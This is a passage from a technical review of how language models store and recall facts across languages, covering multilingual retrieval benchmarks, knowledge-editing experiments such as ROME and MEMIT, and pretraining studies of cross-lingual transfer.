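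On ECLeKTic, most of the improvement came from repeated attempts. Combining 13 attempts in the question's language gained 6.0 points over a single attempt, and using different languages added only another 3.4. This fits Piratla and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. But the two columns are not fully comparable, because for ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues used a method that can select an answer given by only a minority of attempts, rather than a simple majority vote.

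The type of fact may also explain the difference. ECLeKTic facts have no Wikipedia page in the target language, so the model may have learned little in that language that favours a particular wrong answer. CLIKE facts appear in every language, so a model could have learned misleading associations in each one, such as a link between Canada and Toronto.

Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of changing languages. Reasoning once in a language the model chose was 8 to 9 points more accurate than reasoning once in the question's language, with about the same amount of computation. But changing languages several times within one response didn't help. The model kept its answer from before the switch in 99% of cases, so it wasn't making an independent attempt in each new language.

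Diskind and colleagues also counted how often at least one attempt was right. On CLIKE, this was 86.3% with 13 languages and 76.1% with 13 attempts in the question's language. They warn that chance can inflate these figures. A model that guesses at random among ten answers will be right at least once in 13 attempts about 75% of the time.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) found a similar pattern on a test of commonsense reasoning. Asking the model again in the same language soon stopped producing new correct answers, while asking in additional languages continued to produce them. But a model's answers are probably more random in its weaker languages, which would produce more correct answers by chance. A simple vote across languages captured only part of the apparent gain.

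### Which language to ask in

English is the best choice for most general questions. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), no model did better in any of 13 other languages than in English on questions without cultural content. The disadvantage was smaller than average for French and Chinese.

With regional questions, however, models sometimes answer correctly in the original language but not in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* looked at regional questions that models answered correctly in only one of the two languages. The four commercial models got 61% to 73% of these right in the original language, and open models got 36% to 61%. The best language therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

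A model can benefit from a question in the local language even when it answers in English. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), almost all the models tested did better on Chinese and Korean questions in the original than in English translation. Llama 3 models mostly answered the original questions in English, but they were still more accurate than when the questions were translated. The original wording seems to have helped them find the fact, although translation errors could also have contributed to the difference.

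Diskind and colleagues let the model choose a language after considering where information about the subject was likely to exist. The model scored 53.1% on ECLeKTic this way, compared with 51.0% when it was told to use the true source language. Thinking about a subject's origin may itself help the model recall the fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that giving a model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning produced most of the benefit of reasoning, even with reasoning switched off.

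Another way to choose is by certainty. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) samples several answers in English and in a local language, and treats the language whose answers are more similar to each other as the stronger one. It then uses an answer from that language to train the model in the other. This should work if errors are mostly random. But if a model confidently repeats a wrong answer, as it seems to in many of the Japanese CLIKE questions, the method could teach that error to the other language.

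The language of a question can also affect which of two conflicting documents a model uses. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models an English document and a document in another language that contradicted it. On average, the models gave the answer from the non-English document 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that document's language than when it was in English. When the English document merely lacked the fact, closed models such as GPT-5.5 used the other document whichever language the question was in.

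The experiment by Ki and colleagues shows that the language of a question can systematically favour one answer over another. It doesn't directly test stored knowledge, because they excluded facts that the models could answer from memory. If the language of a question has the same effect when facts in the training data conflict, some cross-lingual errors will be biased, and more samples in the same language won't correct them.

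### What a recovered answer proves

If a model without access to documents fails in one language but finds the answer through another, its weights must contain information that supports the answer, though not necessarily the fact itself. One of Diskind and colleagues' models was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied. Going through English, it wrongly answered the University of Buenos Aires. Going through Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata. The model may have recalled this from Spanish text, but La Plata is also a plausible second guess for an Argentine lawyer. A consistent improvement over many questions is much stronger evidence than one success.

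Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate stored facts from good guesses. They gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, stopping just before the answer, and counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply the answer without reasoning. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the subject and the answer. By the first test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but the best models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning.

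Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly. It also produced some correct answers about facts that seemed not to be stored, though less often. These could be inferences, or stored facts that the test had missed. The standard for counting a fact as recalled is strict, so the figures don't mean that a model would fail on a quarter of ordinary questions. But they show that failing to answer a question is weak evidence that the fact is missing. A similar test across languages could give a model the beginning of the Hindi article on Kreeda Bharti, check whether it can supply the founding year, and then ask for the year in Hebrew.

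A fact may be stored in a model even if repeated sampling never produces it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. Such a fact would look absent in a test based on ten responses.

Recovered answers also don't show how a model stores the fact. The model could give the same correct Spanish answer about Stiglitz whether it had one shared copy of the fact, which it could access only weakly from Italian questions, or a separate copy that it could use only in Spanish.

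## Is a fact stored once or once for each language?

If a model answers in both English and Hebrew that Messi plays football, it may be using one stored copy of the fact or a separate copy for each language, so matching answers are weak evidence about how the fact is stored.

Similar states in the middle layers are only slightly better evidence, because one set of weights could respond to "Messi" and a separate set to "מסי", and both could add the same concept to the state. To find out whether the two languages share weights, researchers have to change the weights and see what happens, usually with knowledge editing, which makes a model give a new answer for one chosen fact.

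### What an edit should change

Imagine that a researcher edits a model in English so that it names Vancouver as the capital of Canada. There are three main hypotheses about storage, and they predict different answers in other languages:

- **One store.** All languages use the same weights for the fact. The model should now answer "Vancouver" in German, Hindi and Chinese too.
- **Separate copies.** Each language has its own weights for the fact. The model should still answer "Ottawa" in every language except English.
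- **Partial overlap.** Some languages share weights for the fact, or two languages share only some of the weights. The edit should carry over to some languages, or make "Ottawa" less likely without replacing it.

These predictions hold only if the edit changes the weights that store the original fact. A model could also store a fact once and retrieve it by a different route in each language. An edit to the stored fact would then carry over to Chinese, but an edit to the English route would not.

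### How ROME writes a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It changes a single matrix W, the second weight matrix of one MLP block. In ROME, the key is the list of neuron activations that W receives, and the value is the vector that W produces from it. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, set out the steps:

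1. Run the model on the subject's name, here "Canada", after various random pieces of text. The average of the activations at the name's last token is the key k.
2. Search for a value v that would make the model answer "Vancouver" if the MLP block produced it at that token.
3. Calculate the residual, which is the change the edit has to make: r = v − W × k.
4. Change W so that k produces v, while disturbing the model's other facts as little as possible.

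The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + r × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes which directions the model's keys usually take. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from directions that many other keys use. For the key k, the new matrix produces W × k + r, which is exactly v. For any other key, it adds a multiple of r that is larger the more that key resembles k. MEMIT, a later method, does the same for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

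### Edits in 13 languages

Ifergan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of storage with this approach. They built the CLIKE dataset of about 35,000 facts and tested four 7-billion-parameter models: BLOOM, Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2. For each language, they took 500 facts that the model knew and replaced the right answer with a false one of the same type. They then asked the model about each fact in all 13 languages.

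They compared two measures for each pair of languages A and B:

consistency = facts right in both A and B ÷ facts right in A

sharing = edits that work in both A and B ÷ edits that work in A

The first is the same as the transfer score in the English and Swahili example. In the second, an edit made in language A works in language B only if the model gives the new, false answer in B.

Sharing was much lower than consistency, especially between languages with different scripts. For these pairs, BLOOM had the highest averages of the four models, with 36% for consistency and only 8.4% for sharing. Among languages with the same script, Mistral had the highest averages, with 54.7% for consistency and 37.6% for sharing. The two measures disagreed for Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which were more consistent with languages in the Latin script than with one another, even though edits carried over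 better among the three.

There were exceptions. In BLOOM, 28% of Italian edits carried over to Hindi. In Mistral and Llama 2, an unusually large number of edits worked in exactly four languages. These were usually English, French, Italian and Spanish, the only languages in the dataset that use the Latin script.

These results rule out a single store that every edit reaches, and they fit partial overlap better than fully separate copies. But the sharing scores probably underestimate how much the languages share. If an English edit stops the model from answering "Ottawa" in Hindi but doesn't make it answer "Vancouver", that counts as no sharing. Some edits also failed in their own language. With MEMIT, BLOOM gave the new answer for 92% of English edits but only 19% of Hebrew ones, so its Hebrew scores are based on fewer than 100 edits.

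Ifergan and colleagues also found that if a model recalled a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, it had a 40% to 60% chance of recalling it in a Latin-script one, but only a 10% to 20% chance the other way round. They interpret this as stronger transfer from Cyrillic to Latin script. The simpler explanation is that the models recall more facts in the Latin-script languages. For example, if a model recalls 300 facts in English and 75 in Russian, with 45 in common, the shared facts are 60% of the Russian ones but only 15% of the English ones.

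Further training in a second language did little to create shared storage. Hebrew-Mistral is a version of Mistral with extra training on Hebrew and English. It recalled 18% of its English facts in Hebrew, but only 6% of edits made in English carried over to Hebrew, and 10% of edits made in Hebrew carried over to English. In a Chinese version of Llama 2, 4% of edits carried over from English to Chinese and 2% from Chinese to English.

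The paper also estimates how much accuracy would rise if languages fully shared facts. On average, the four models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13. Full sharing would therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about 54%. The main text gives 53%, but the abstract gives "up to 150%", even in the published 2025 version. The abstract seems to express the new total as a percentage of the old one, as does a table in the paper that marks a rise from 59% to 90% as 152%. Even 54% may be too high, because a model has more chances to guess correctly in 13 languages than in one.

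### Script or related languages?

Ifergan and colleagues conclude that script is a dominant factor in whether languages share a stored fact, probably because of how models split words into tokens. A name spelled the same in French and English would produce a similar key, so editing the fact in one language would affect the other.

But script can't be the whole explanation. Ifergan and colleagues find fairly high sharing between Hindi and Bengali in BLOOM and Mistral. Although they count the two languages as one script group, Bengali has its own script, so the two use different characters for names.

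*Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal, D and Singh, 2024) provides stronger evidence on this point, although it also describes its results as a difference between scripts. The models judged whether a statement was true or false, and each edit reversed one judgement. The edits used MEND, a method in which a second network learns how to change the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of reworded statements that got the new judgement after edits to layers 5 to 8 of mBERT.

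| Edited in | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.6 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 72.1 |
| Hindi | 59.9 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Edits made in Hindi carried over to Gujarati and Bengali far better than to English, French or Spanish. The three languages are related but use different scripts, so related languages can apparently share a good deal without a common script. More than 90% of the model's judgements on unrelated Gujarati and Bengali statements stayed the same, so the edits did not simply disrupt the model in these languages.

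The low scores in the table are hard to interpret, because a model choosing between true and false can get about half of the judgements right by chance. The results also depend on which layers are edited. When Beniwal and colleagues edited layers 1 to 4 instead, the score from English to Hindi fell from 75.4% to 58.9%. The original facts were stored the same way in both cases, so transfer must depend partly on the edit itself.

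### Why an English edit may miss in Hindi

Verma and colleagues used the mathematics of ROME to work out why edits fail to carry over to other languages. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

An edit can fail in the target language for two reasons. The subject's name may produce a different key in that language, so little of the change takes effect. Or the change may take effect but push the model in the wrong direction for that language.

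The key-space term, α, measures how much of the change takes effect. If k₁ is the English key and k₂ is the key in the target language, then:

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

When α is 1, the whole change takes effect in the target language, and when it is 0, none of it does.

The value-space terms describe the direction. Let r₁ be the residual for the English edit, and r₂ the residual that an edit made directly in the target language would need. The English edit adds α × r₁ in the target language, which leaves a gap:

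gap = r₂ − α × r₁

Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part that runs parallel to r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

r₂ = γ × r₁ + orthogonal part

The size of the gap relative to r₁ is then:

(|gap| ÷ |r₁|)² = (γ − α)² + (|orthogonal part| ÷ |r₁|)²

As an example, let the vectors have two numbers each, and let C be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect. The English key is (1, 0), and the English edit has to add r₁ = (10, 0). The German key is (0.2, 1), and a German edit would have to add r₂ = (5, 9).

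ROME's update multiplies the first number of any key by 10 and adds the result to the first number of the output. For the English key, it adds (10, 0), as it should. For the German key, it adds only (2, 0), so α is 0.2. The gap is (5, 9) − (2, 0) = (3, 9).

Since r₂ is half of r₁ plus (0, 9), γ is 0.5 and the relative size of the orthogonal part is 0.9. The formula gives 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90, the same as (3² + 9²) ÷ 10². If the German key were more like the English one, α could rise to 0.5 and the first term would be zero. The remaining 0.81 would stay, because the English edit has no component in the direction (0, 9). If α rose to 1, the edit would overshoot and the total would be 1.06, the same as with no edit.

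The numbers in this example are close to the averages for German at layer 20 of Llama 3.1, where Verma and colleagues made their ROME edits.

| Target language | α | γ | Relative size of orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Chinese scored higher than both, although all three use scripts unrelated to the Latin alphabet. Verma and colleagues suggest that word order matters, since English and Chinese put the verb before the object while Hindi and Urdu put it last. That is possible, but four languages are too few to test it.

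The orthogonal part accounts for most of the gap in all four languages. The choice of layer does not explain this, because the relative size of the orthogonal part was still between 0.77 and 0.80 when Verma and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each of 82 facts. They conclude that an English edit lacks most of what the other languages need. According to Verma and colleagues, *CLM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for editing across languages, also found that edits in different languages point in nearly orthogonal directions.

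### The same fact in different English words

Two English versions of a fact also have a large orthogonal part, so finding one between languages isn't evidence of separate storage. Verma and colleagues compared the original English prompt for 21 facts with a paraphrase, an inverted version ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y") and translations. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the two residuals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

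| Compared with the original English prompt | Relative size of orthogonal part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Inverted English | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.92 | 0.20 |

By this measure, the German prompt is about as close to the original as English paraphrases are. If a large orthogonal part meant separate storage, the model would also need a separate copy of the fact for each English paraphrase. Chinese, Hindi and Urdu are further from the original, so language does seem to add some difference, but much less than the orthogonal part alone suggests.

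Part of this difference may come from the language of the answer rather than from how the fact is stored. The residual for an edit has to make the model write the new answer in the language of that edit, so the Hindi and English residuals would probably differ even if both languages used one store. Verma and colleagues didn't separate the content of the answer from its language.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the English residual predicts the target-language residual across many facts. At layer 20, it explained less than 4% of the variation with each of three prediction methods. The English and German residuals still point in similar directions, so much of what they share may be the same for every fact. The weak prediction is better evidence that the needed change is specific to each language, although Verma and colleagues don't report how well one English version would predict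 another.

### When German does better than English

English edits made with ROME on Llama 3.1 worked better in German than in English, so the effect of an edit doesn't simply weaken with distance from English. Verma and colleagues report efficacy, the share of facts for which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits, efficacy was 50.8% in English and 72.6% in German. On zsRE, another test set, it was 76.1% in English and 82.8% in German. In Gemma, English scored higher.

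Part of the explanation is that efficacy doesn't account for what the model preferred before the edit. Verma and colleagues also measured how far each edit moved the model's preference from the old answer towards the new one, on a logarithmic scale. On zsRE, English edits moved it by 0.94 in English but only 0.37 in German. German efficacy was probably higher because the model already preferred more of the new answers in German.

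On CounterFact, however, the edits did have more effect in German, with a shift of 0.38 compared with 0.24 in English. German edits moved the English answers by 0.88, far more than the English edits did. ROME seems to have worked badly in English on this model, and an edit that fails in English is a poor test of whether English facts carry over to other languages.

On CounterFact, the edits had essentially no effect in Hindi, where the average shift was slightly negative. Efficacy was still 49.6%, but this isn't evidence of transfer, because the model must have preferred many of the new answers before the edits.

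AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that protects existing facts more strictly, gives clearer results. On Llama 3.1 and CounterFact, its English edits shifted preferences by 7.9 in English, 4.6 in German, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. This fits partial overlap between where English and German facts are stored, and almost no overlap between English and the other three languages. But on Gemma, English edits shifted preferences by 13.8 in English, 8.6 in Hindi and 9.9 in Urdu. AlphaEdit barely changed Gemma's English answers on zsRE, so its results on that model are hard to trust.

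Verma and colleagues tried to repair the keys by training layers 16 to 25 to produce similar states for the same subject in different languages. In Llama 3.1, this raised α from 0.21 to 0.86 for German and from 0.02 to 0.52 for Urdu. ROME's efficacy improved by 12.5 points in Urdu and 5.9 in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell by 11.5 points in German. The training also lowered accuracy on a separate language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points.

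They attribute the mixed results to the orthogonal part, which remained large. But the training also seems to have overshot, because on average α ended up well above γ in all four languages. For Urdu, the squared relative gap grew from about 0.81 to 0.97, yet edits worked better. Across individual facts, too, the relative gap correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than one made in the target language. So the decomposition, though exact, is little help in predicting which edits will succeed.

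### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

All of these experiments face the same objection: an edit may work without touching the original fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly in English. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much the MLP blocks around each layer contributed to the answer. They then used ROME to edit the fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as:

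rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − before) ÷ (1 − before)

Edits did not work best where tracing found the fact, although they should have if an edit has to replace the stored fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there.

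The near-zero relationship is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the high scores also support the objection, because ROME could override a fact with edits in layers 4 to 9 even when tracing placed the fact in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

An edit can therefore fail to transfer between languages even when they share one store for the fact. Suppose English and Chinese both use one store for Canada's capital. ROME may leave that store unchanged and instead add a new response to the English key for "Canada", strong enough to override "Ottawa". The Chinese name produces a different key, which doesn't trigger the new response, so the model still answers 渥太华 (Ottawa).

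A successful transfer can also be misleading. Many names are spelled the same in English and German, so they produce similar keys. An edit to the English key could therefore override the German answer even if each language had its own copy of the original fact. The strong effect of script in the results of Ifergan and colleagues may reflect how models recognise names more than where they store facts.

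Ifergan and colleagues compared three editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning), and the results had a correlation of 0.87, so their findings are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one method. But all three methods change the middle layers, so they could share a limitation. Verma and colleagues accept the objection and say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

### Several sets of weights for one fact

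Another approach is to find the components a model already uses for a fact, instead of writing a new fact into it. Some researchers look for knowledge neurons, which are MLP neurons that make a model more likely to state a fact when strengthened and less likely when suppressed. Yuheng Chen and others (2024) describe "language-independent" knowledge neurons, which serve the same fact in more than one language. Sun and colleagues found similar neurons for "United States" and "Washington" in several languages. Ifergan and colleagues point out that studies of neurons show a connection between languages but don't measure how much knowledge the languages share.

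Chen and others also describe "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning different sets of neurons can encode the same fact. A model could therefore have both a shared set of neurons for a fact and additional sets for particular languages.

Even within English, a model may store the same fact in several sets of weights. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) compared different ways of asking about the same fact, such as open questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and judging whether a statement is true. For each combination of fact and question type, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needs for that combination only.

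The researchers found such sets in all four models they tested. For facts about official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the type of question it belonged to. Accuracy fell by no more than 8% when other types of question asked for the same fact, or when the same type asked for other facts. The sets also carried much of the information needed for the answer. When the researchers hid the country's name and restored only one set's activations, the model recovered at least 69% of the accuracy it had lost.

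Elhelo and colleagues found a similar separation in 105 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during training. They looked for cases where the model could already retrieve a fact for one type of question and could answer a second type about many other facts. If each fact were stored once, the model should also be able to retrieve that fact for the second type. It failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 cases.

This is good evidence against a single store that works equally well for every question, but it doesn't rule out a shared core. The search penalises any set of components that affects other types of question, so it tends to leave out components that all types use. If the model kept the link between France and Paris in one place and used separate weights to pass it to each type of question, the search would find mainly the separate weights. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a set may not contain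 the whole fact.

Their results suggest that reasoning can help a model get around a damaged or weak route to a fact. For facts about the countries of landmarks, switching off the weights for a type of question lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B by between 20% and 72% when it answered directly, but by between 12% and 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more dependent on the weights for other types of question. If languages work the same way, this could explain why going through another language helps models recall facts they miss in the language of the question.

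Elhelo and colleagues call the question of shared or language-specific storage "largely unanswered". Their method compares types of question, and it could help to answer this one if researchers compared languages instead. They would look for weights whose removal makes a model lose a fact in English but not in Hindi, and for weights whose removal makes it lose the fact in both. Finding only the first kind would support separate copies, and finding both would support partial overlap. The test would also need to compare two English paraphrases of the same question, since a difference between English and Hindi means little if the paraphrases differ just as much.

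## What in training decides whether a fact carries over to other languages?

An edit to a finished model may bypass the weights that hold the original fact. Experiments on training avoid this problem because researchers can count or control the texts a model learns from. If a fact never appears in the Persian texts and the model still gets it right in Persian more often than chance, it must be using something it learned in another language. If the fact does appear in Persian, the model may have learned a new copy, or only a better way to retrieve the copy it already had.

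### Facts that appear more often

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* follows OLMo 7B, an open model trained mainly on English, from the start of its training to 1.7 trillion tokens. The researchers tested saved versions of the model on 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly rose. Accuracy levelled off even earlier in Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean, but kept improving in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet.

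They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its answer. For the capital of France in Chinese, these are the documents with both 法国 and 巴黎. The count is less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, because "France" and "Paris" look the same in English and French text.

At the end of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was already as strong after 125 billion tokens. But it was measured across groups of facts, and frequency is a weaker guide to whether the model recalls an individual fact. For each language, the researchers chose the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't.

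| Language | Threshold (documents) | Correct predictions | Facts recalled below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The model gets about 80% of the English facts right, so predicting success every time would nearly match the English result.

The last column contains the facts the model recalls even though they are rare in that language. The paper attributes most of them to transfer from English. They are mainly facts with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, though in languages with the Latin alphabet they also include others, such as a person's citizenship. From about 50,000 training steps onwards, the model's states for a question and its English version were closer for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

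This is suggestive, but a model can often guess a continent. Also, an Arabic fact that appears in 3,000 documents counts as "rare", though the model could easily have learned it from Arabic text.

The frequency results fit the idea that a model learns a fact separately in each language, but they don't establish it, because a fact that is common in Catalan text is usually common in English text too. More Catalan examples could also make it easier for the model to retrieve, from Catalan, a single copy of the fact that its languages share. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to control the training data.

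### When a small model shares a fact

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on pairs of invented languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random words. The two languages shared no template words but used the same names, cities and years. The facts were where and when invented people were born and died. Between 0% and 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

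The models answered more than 99% of questions correctly in the language they had learned the fact in, even with a new template. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. One model transferred all of the years but not all of the cities.

To see what distinguished the models, Blum and colleagues compared their internal states for the same fact:

unification score = average of (similarity between languages ÷ similarity within a language)

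If two sentences about a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language but only 0.45 between languages, the score for that fact is 0.5. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Part of this correlation may arise because both rise with the share of facts that appear in both languages. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the data and observed the effect on transfer.

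They argue that a model separates two languages when the language of a sentence is easy to extract and helps to predict the answer. Suppose 30% of the people described in one language were born in Madrid, but only 5% of those described in the other. Early in training, before the model has learned about individual people, the language of a sentence improves its predictions of where they were born, so it learns to tell the languages apart.

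Blum and colleagues added facts about new people to the training data. In one version, the added facts made every city and year equally common in both languages. In another, the same added facts widened the existing differences in frequency between the languages. Facts carried over better in the balanced version, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

Replacing the word tokenizer with one that reads single characters made the language harder to extract and improved transfer, because the model now had to read several characters before it could recognise the language. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made transfer worse again. Adding more templates to each language helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

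This explains why a distinctive script could hinder transfer, as in Greek. It also gives another reason why facts that appear in both languages help other facts transfer, which is that the language then predicts the answer less well. In four recent models, including Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, Blum and colleagues found that answers were more consistent with the English ones in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the source language was Japanese or Chinese, shared vocabulary explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

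Models that later transferred poorly went through an early phase in which their states grouped sentences by language rather than by fact. Larger models may have more time to recover from this. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank studied three multilingual models during pretraining and found that their representations were language-specific at first and gradually converged. But that convergence could cover common concepts and still leave out some facts.

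Blum and colleagues tested the model on facts it had never seen in the second language, so any accuracy above chance came from what it had learned in the first language.

### When even the names have different tokens

A person's name was the same token in both invented languages, which gave them a great advantage over English and Arabic. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on two languages, and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, always in different words.

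They then estimated how much each appearance of a fact added to accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

accuracy in A = constant + a × appearances in A + b × appearances in B

value of an appearance in B = 100% × b ÷ a

If one appearance of a fact in English raises English accuracy by 0.02 points and one appearance in Arabic raises it by 0.002, the Arabic appearance is worth 10% as much as the English one. For English and Arabic, this value averaged over both directions was 0.9% in the small model and 5.9% in the large one. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the small model.

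English and Arabic differ in grammar and script as well as vocabulary. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in the second copy. They found no sign of transfer, as the value was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one. When they forced matching tokens to share 20% of their vectors, the value rose to 8.6%. Sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%.

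Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the value from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same method raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. With a shuffled dictionary, the value for Arabic was only 3.0%, and spelling Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%. The tokens therefore have to mean the same thing, since a common alphabet is not enough, at least for unrelated languages.

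Gaber and colleagues conclude that the models learn the same fact twice, once in each language. Their study offers some of the best evidence that models store separate copies, because a fact the model had seen many times in one language was hardly any easier to learn in the other. The evidence isn't conclusive, since training in the second language might have only taught the model to retrieve the first copy. But the token vectors for the two copies of English had a similar overall structure, while the vectors for equivalent tokens didn't match, which makes two separate copies of the fact more likely.

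The percentages don't measure the share of facts that transfer, because the formula treats every appearance alike, while accuracy rises quickly with the first appearances and then more slowly. The large model also did better than the small one on English and Arabic, so much larger models may share more across languages.

### Removing facts from Persian text

Researchers can test transfer between natural languages with real facts if they can delete those facts from the training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text. They continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed information about the subjects of 500 facts.

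The strictest version of the Persian text had no sentence that named any of the subjects. As a control, the researchers removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer. They gave each model five possible answers per question. The wrong answers were plausible, such as a country's largest city when that isn't the capital. The table gives percent accuracy in Persian.

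| Persian training text | All facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No sentence with both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| No sentence with the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subjects only in neutral sentences | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

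Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left a lot of information in place, probably because a document can name them in different sentences. Removing every mention of the subject lowered accuracy by 14 points. Removing text at random had no such effect, so the drop came from the missing information, not from having less text. This part of the model's performance depends on learning from Persian, whether that creates a new copy of the fact or a better route to the English copy.

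The rest gives an estimate of transfer. Without the subjects, the model was right in Persian about 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong. If the second figure is the success rate of guessing, about a fifth of the facts it got right in English carried over:

(39.9 − 24.4) ÷ (100 − 24.4) = 0.21

Some of the correct English answers were also guesses, so the share for facts the model really knew in English could be higher.

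In Oji and colleagues' experiments, a model that knew English but had never seen the subjects' names in Persian scored 32.4%, almost as much as the 35.0% scored by a model that learned only from the complete Persian text. This comparison makes transfer look better than they suggest when they call it very limited.

The missing names may explain many of the failures, because the model never saw them in Persian script. Oji and colleagues tried to allow for this by putting the names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive sentences taught the model only a shallow version of each name, so the experiment isn't a fair test of whether familiarity with a name helps.

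How often a subject appeared in the English text strongly affected whether facts about it transferred to Persian. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, transfer was close to the level of guessing. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model got 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. In the upper part of that range, the model trained on the complete Persian text reached 82%.

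The results for Persian subjects, such as historical figures from Iran, are less informative. Oji and colleagues report that 25.0% of these facts transferred, compared with 41.5% of general ones. But the model's English accuracy on the Persian subjects was only 21.1%, about the same as guessing among five answers. The 25.0% comes from about 24 facts, most of which the model may never have known. With randomly chosen wrong answers, the transfer rate rose to 55.2%, because a Persian name makes an Iranian city easy to guess.

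### Teaching new facts to a trained model

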